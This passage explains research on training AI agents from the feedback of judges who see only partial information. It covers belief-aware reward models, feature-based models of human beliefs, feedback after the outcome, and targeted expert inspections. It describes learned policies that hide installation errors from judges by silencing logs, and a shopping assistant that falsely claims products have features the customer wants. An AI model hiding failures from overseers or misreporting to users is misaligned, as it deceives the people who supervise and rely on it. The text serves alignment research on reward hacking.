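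The CUDA example has no such solution. A silent log could always mean that the agent hid a failure, even if the agent stopped before installing anything, so the judge never sees a trajectory that clearly shows the value of stopping. A successful installation also looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Both successes have a return of 11, but if the judge thinks they are equally likely, returns of 21 with the messages off and 1 with them on would fit the judge's comparisons equally well. With those returns, if the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors would appear to be worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5. A learner with a perfect model of the judge could therefore still learn to hide errors.

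### Training with a model of the judge

Lang and colleagues tested this approach on the two installation examples. They used the same kind of simulation as in the last section and changed only how the reward model predicts the judge's choices. The belief-aware version first averages the total reward over all the trajectories the judge considers possible, then applies the logistic curve.

The table shows the policies, with their true average returns in brackets. As before, h is the judge's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, and the NumPy returns are relative to skipping the installation.

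| Case | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, h = 0.5 | Hides errors (3) | Hides errors (3) | Logs errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, 10% success, h = 0.9 | Logs errors (−2.5) | Stops (1) | Stops (1) |
| NumPy, 50% success, t = 0.9 | Skips it (0) | Default log (2) | Default log (2) |
| NumPy, 50% success, t = 0.1 | Verbose log (1.5) | Default log (2) | Default log (2) |

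Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training found it in none. In both NumPy cases, the comparisons determine the return function, so the theory predicts that belief-aware training will succeed. The theory also explains why it failed in the first CUDA case, where training produced a return function that fits the judge's choices but rewards hiding errors.

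The other CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. Its larger margin may have helped. Stopping beats the next-best option by 3.5 in that case, whereas logging errors beats hiding them by only 0.5 in the first. A learner that picks a compatible return function more or less arbitrarily is less likely to reverse the ranking when the margin is large.

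These results come from very small environments, and the researchers gave the learner the judge's exact beliefs. They show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with people.

Checking the results is also a practical problem. In the last case, the default log has an apparent return of −0.25 and the verbose log 1.5, although the default log is actually better. A developer who asked the same judge to evaluate both agents would conclude that belief-aware training had made the agent worse.

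### When the model of the judge is slightly wrong

A real learner would have to estimate the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the learned returns. If ρ is the size of the error in B, the error in the returns is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1),

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared returns. Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a return function, and X is one over the square of the smallest factor. X is therefore large when B nearly erases some difference between trajectories. The same bound applies to the estimated value of every policy.

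The bound can be very loose. In the example with unreliable reports, X is 9 and Y is 1. Suppose the learner assumes the reports are right 68 percent of the time, when the true figure is 66.7 percent. The bound allows an error of about 58 in the returns, but the actual error is only 0.16. A tighter bound from the same paper, for cases like this one where B has an inverse, allows about 1.1.

The NumPy example shows more directly how much error a learner can tolerate. If the true trust is t but the learner assumes t̂, it values a quiet success at 5t/t̂. It chooses the default log as long as this value is above 4, the value of a success with the verbose log. Underestimating the judge's trust therefore does no harm here, but overestimating it by more than a quarter leads to the wrong policy. If t is at least 0.8, no possible overestimate is that large, whereas if t is 0.1, assuming 0.13 is enough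 to make the learner choose the verbose log.

### Choosing among compatible return functions

If the ambiguity isn't zero, a correct model of the judge can lead to a worse policy than the standard method. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions. Two look identical to the judge and have the same true return of 1, while the third looks different and has a return of 2. The standard learner gets all three right because averaging two equal returns doesn't change them. A belief-aware learner whose judge thinks the first two are equally likely could infer returns of 11, −9 and 2, which make the first action look best. These fit the comparisons just as well as the true returns because 11 and −9 also average 1.

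The learner therefore needs a way to choose among the return functions that fit. Choosing the one with the smallest numbers would work in this example, since it gives both identical-looking actions a return of 1. But it would also give the two repairs equal returns, so the robot would not learn to prefer the thorough one.

A more cautious rule would be to judge each policy by the worst return function that fits the comparisons. In the repair example, any amount of return can shift from one kind of repair to the other without affecting the fit, so a robot that always makes thorough repairs has no guaranteed minimum return. The learner can be sure of a robot's value only if its successful repairs are half quick and half thorough, exactly as the judge expects, so under this rule the robot would learn to match the judge's guesses. Known limits on the returns would make the rule less extreme.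 Lang and colleagues leave the search for a good rule to future work.

### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose describing a judge's beliefs with features rather than with probability distributions over complete trajectories, which people don't form and nobody could write down for a complex environment. Each trajectory has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees, each weighted by how much the judge values that feature. The judge's feedback follows the same formula but uses the degrees to which the judge believes the features are present.

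One of their examples concerns computer code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity (whether the code does what it should). If the judge evaluates several programs, misses a vulnerability in one and notices none in the others, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a return function that rewards them would fit it perfectly.

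Adding one program with a vulnerability that the judge does notice solves the problem. Suppose the judge gives a score of 2 to the program with the missed vulnerability and −3 to an otherwise identical program with an obvious one. The learner infers that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5. If it can detect the vulnerability that the judge missed, it can correct that program's score from 2 to −3.

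More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that the judge believes the examples have. The judge must sometimes recognise each kind of flaw that matters, which is a much weaker requirement than evaluating every example correctly. The requirement still can't be met for flaws that no judge can recognise.

The main version of this theory assumes numeric feedback. Comparisons can reveal less because they show only differences between the options. For instance, if all the programs in the examples are valid, comparisons cannot reveal how much the judge values validity, although scores can.

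Prior knowledge about the judge's values can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, a judge who sees a robot hand and a button from below cannot tell how high either one is. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one position and subtracting 1 for pressing in its vertical mirror image would not change the judge's feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the learner knows that only pressing the button can earn a reward and that mirror-image positions are equally good.

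Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of these activations. The learner's features don't have to match the judge's, as long as the learner can express the judge's features and beliefs in terms of its own. The proposed method has three steps:

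1. Show the model only what the judge saw, and record its activations.
2. Fit a linear function of these activations to the judge's feedback.
3. Apply the same function to the model's activations when it reads the full trajectory, and use the result as the return.

In the installation example, the reward model might learn from visible errors that failed installations are bad, and could then recognise a hidden failure when given the full record. If the judge simply lacks information, this is ordinary RLHF except that, during training, the reward model is given no more information than the judge had.

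The method is harder to apply when the judge sees everything but misunderstands it, because the model in the first step would have to misunderstand the same things. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model that imitates a person's mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally, in which case the learner would attribute knowledge to the judge that they don't have. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and they describe this step as the most speculative.

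### Feedback after the outcome

A more direct solution is to give the judge more information, which reduces the ambiguity because fewer trajectories look alike. In the shopping experiment described earlier, Liang and colleagues let simulated customers see the outcome of a purchase before comparing the assistants.

Each conversation was about one of ten kinds of product, such as televisions. The assistant's table listed a price and eight features for each option, but sometimes left a feature unspecified. For each of the three tasks (shopping, restaurants and courses), the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, used 10,000 for training and tested the assistants on 1,200 further examples. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models now several generations old. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

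In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two of them did, while the assistant trained on feedback given after the outcome said that none did.

This honesty carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained the assistants only on shopping, then tested them on three general benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Assistants trained on feedback given after the outcome improved, while those trained on immediate feedback did worse than before training.

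Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to distort its description of the products, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation. This is true of errors that the assistant's words cannot influence, but the assistant can still influence which product the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one television will work well, the assistant earns a higher reward by recommending it.

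The customer must also be able to recognise a bad outcome. Someone who buys a television will soon notice the wrong resolution, but may never discover that a cheaper model would have done just as well. The researchers therefore tested two versions, one in which the customer learned only part of the outcome and one in which they learned all of it. Both versions aligned satisfaction with the true return.

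If a security flaw takes five years to cause damage, the developer would have to rely on simulation, and a simulator that misses the flaw would leave the judge no better informed. Waiting can also make things worse if the agent can change what the judge wants. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would be happier with the conspiracy theories after he had come to believe them.

### A few expensive evaluations

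If giving every judge full information is too expensive, developers could provide it for some evaluations and rely on cheap, partial information for the rest. Lang and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to modelling the judge's beliefs, and cite work by Mallen and Belrose on dividing a fixed budget between labels of different quality.

The ambiguity theorem shows why a few kinds of labor-intensive evaluation might be enough. In the repair example, the easier comparisons reveal that the two repairs average 2. If an expert inspects one successful thorough repair and the comparisons put its value at 3, the quick repair must be worth 1. The CUDA example needs two such inspections, one of a successful installation and one of a hidden failure. The number of different trajectories to inspect depends on how many independent changes the ambiguity allows, and can be much smaller than the total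 number.

The expert would have to repeat each comparison many times to measure a difference precisely, but far fewer times to find out which repair is better. A Bradley–Terry judge with full information prefers the thorough repair to the quick one 88 percent of the time, so 20 independent comparisons would almost certainly be enough to identify the better one.

This calculation assumes the developer knows which trajectories look alike and what the ordinary judge believes about them. In a complex system, the most dangerous ambiguity may involve something nobody has thought of. It therefore seems sensible to inspect some randomly chosen trajectories as well as those chosen using the theory, and to check whether failures occur in trajectories with silent logs as often as the judge assumes.

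The judge could also ask the AI system what happened, but would need a way to get truthful answers and to translate the system's internal concepts into human ones. Lang and colleagues compare this to a problem they describe as unsolved, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer.

Full access also doesn't guarantee understanding. Lang and Forré give the example of a judge who reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof but lacks the expertise to tell whether it is correct. Even a resource-intensive evaluation that showed this judge everything would not help them tell correct proofs from incorrect ones.
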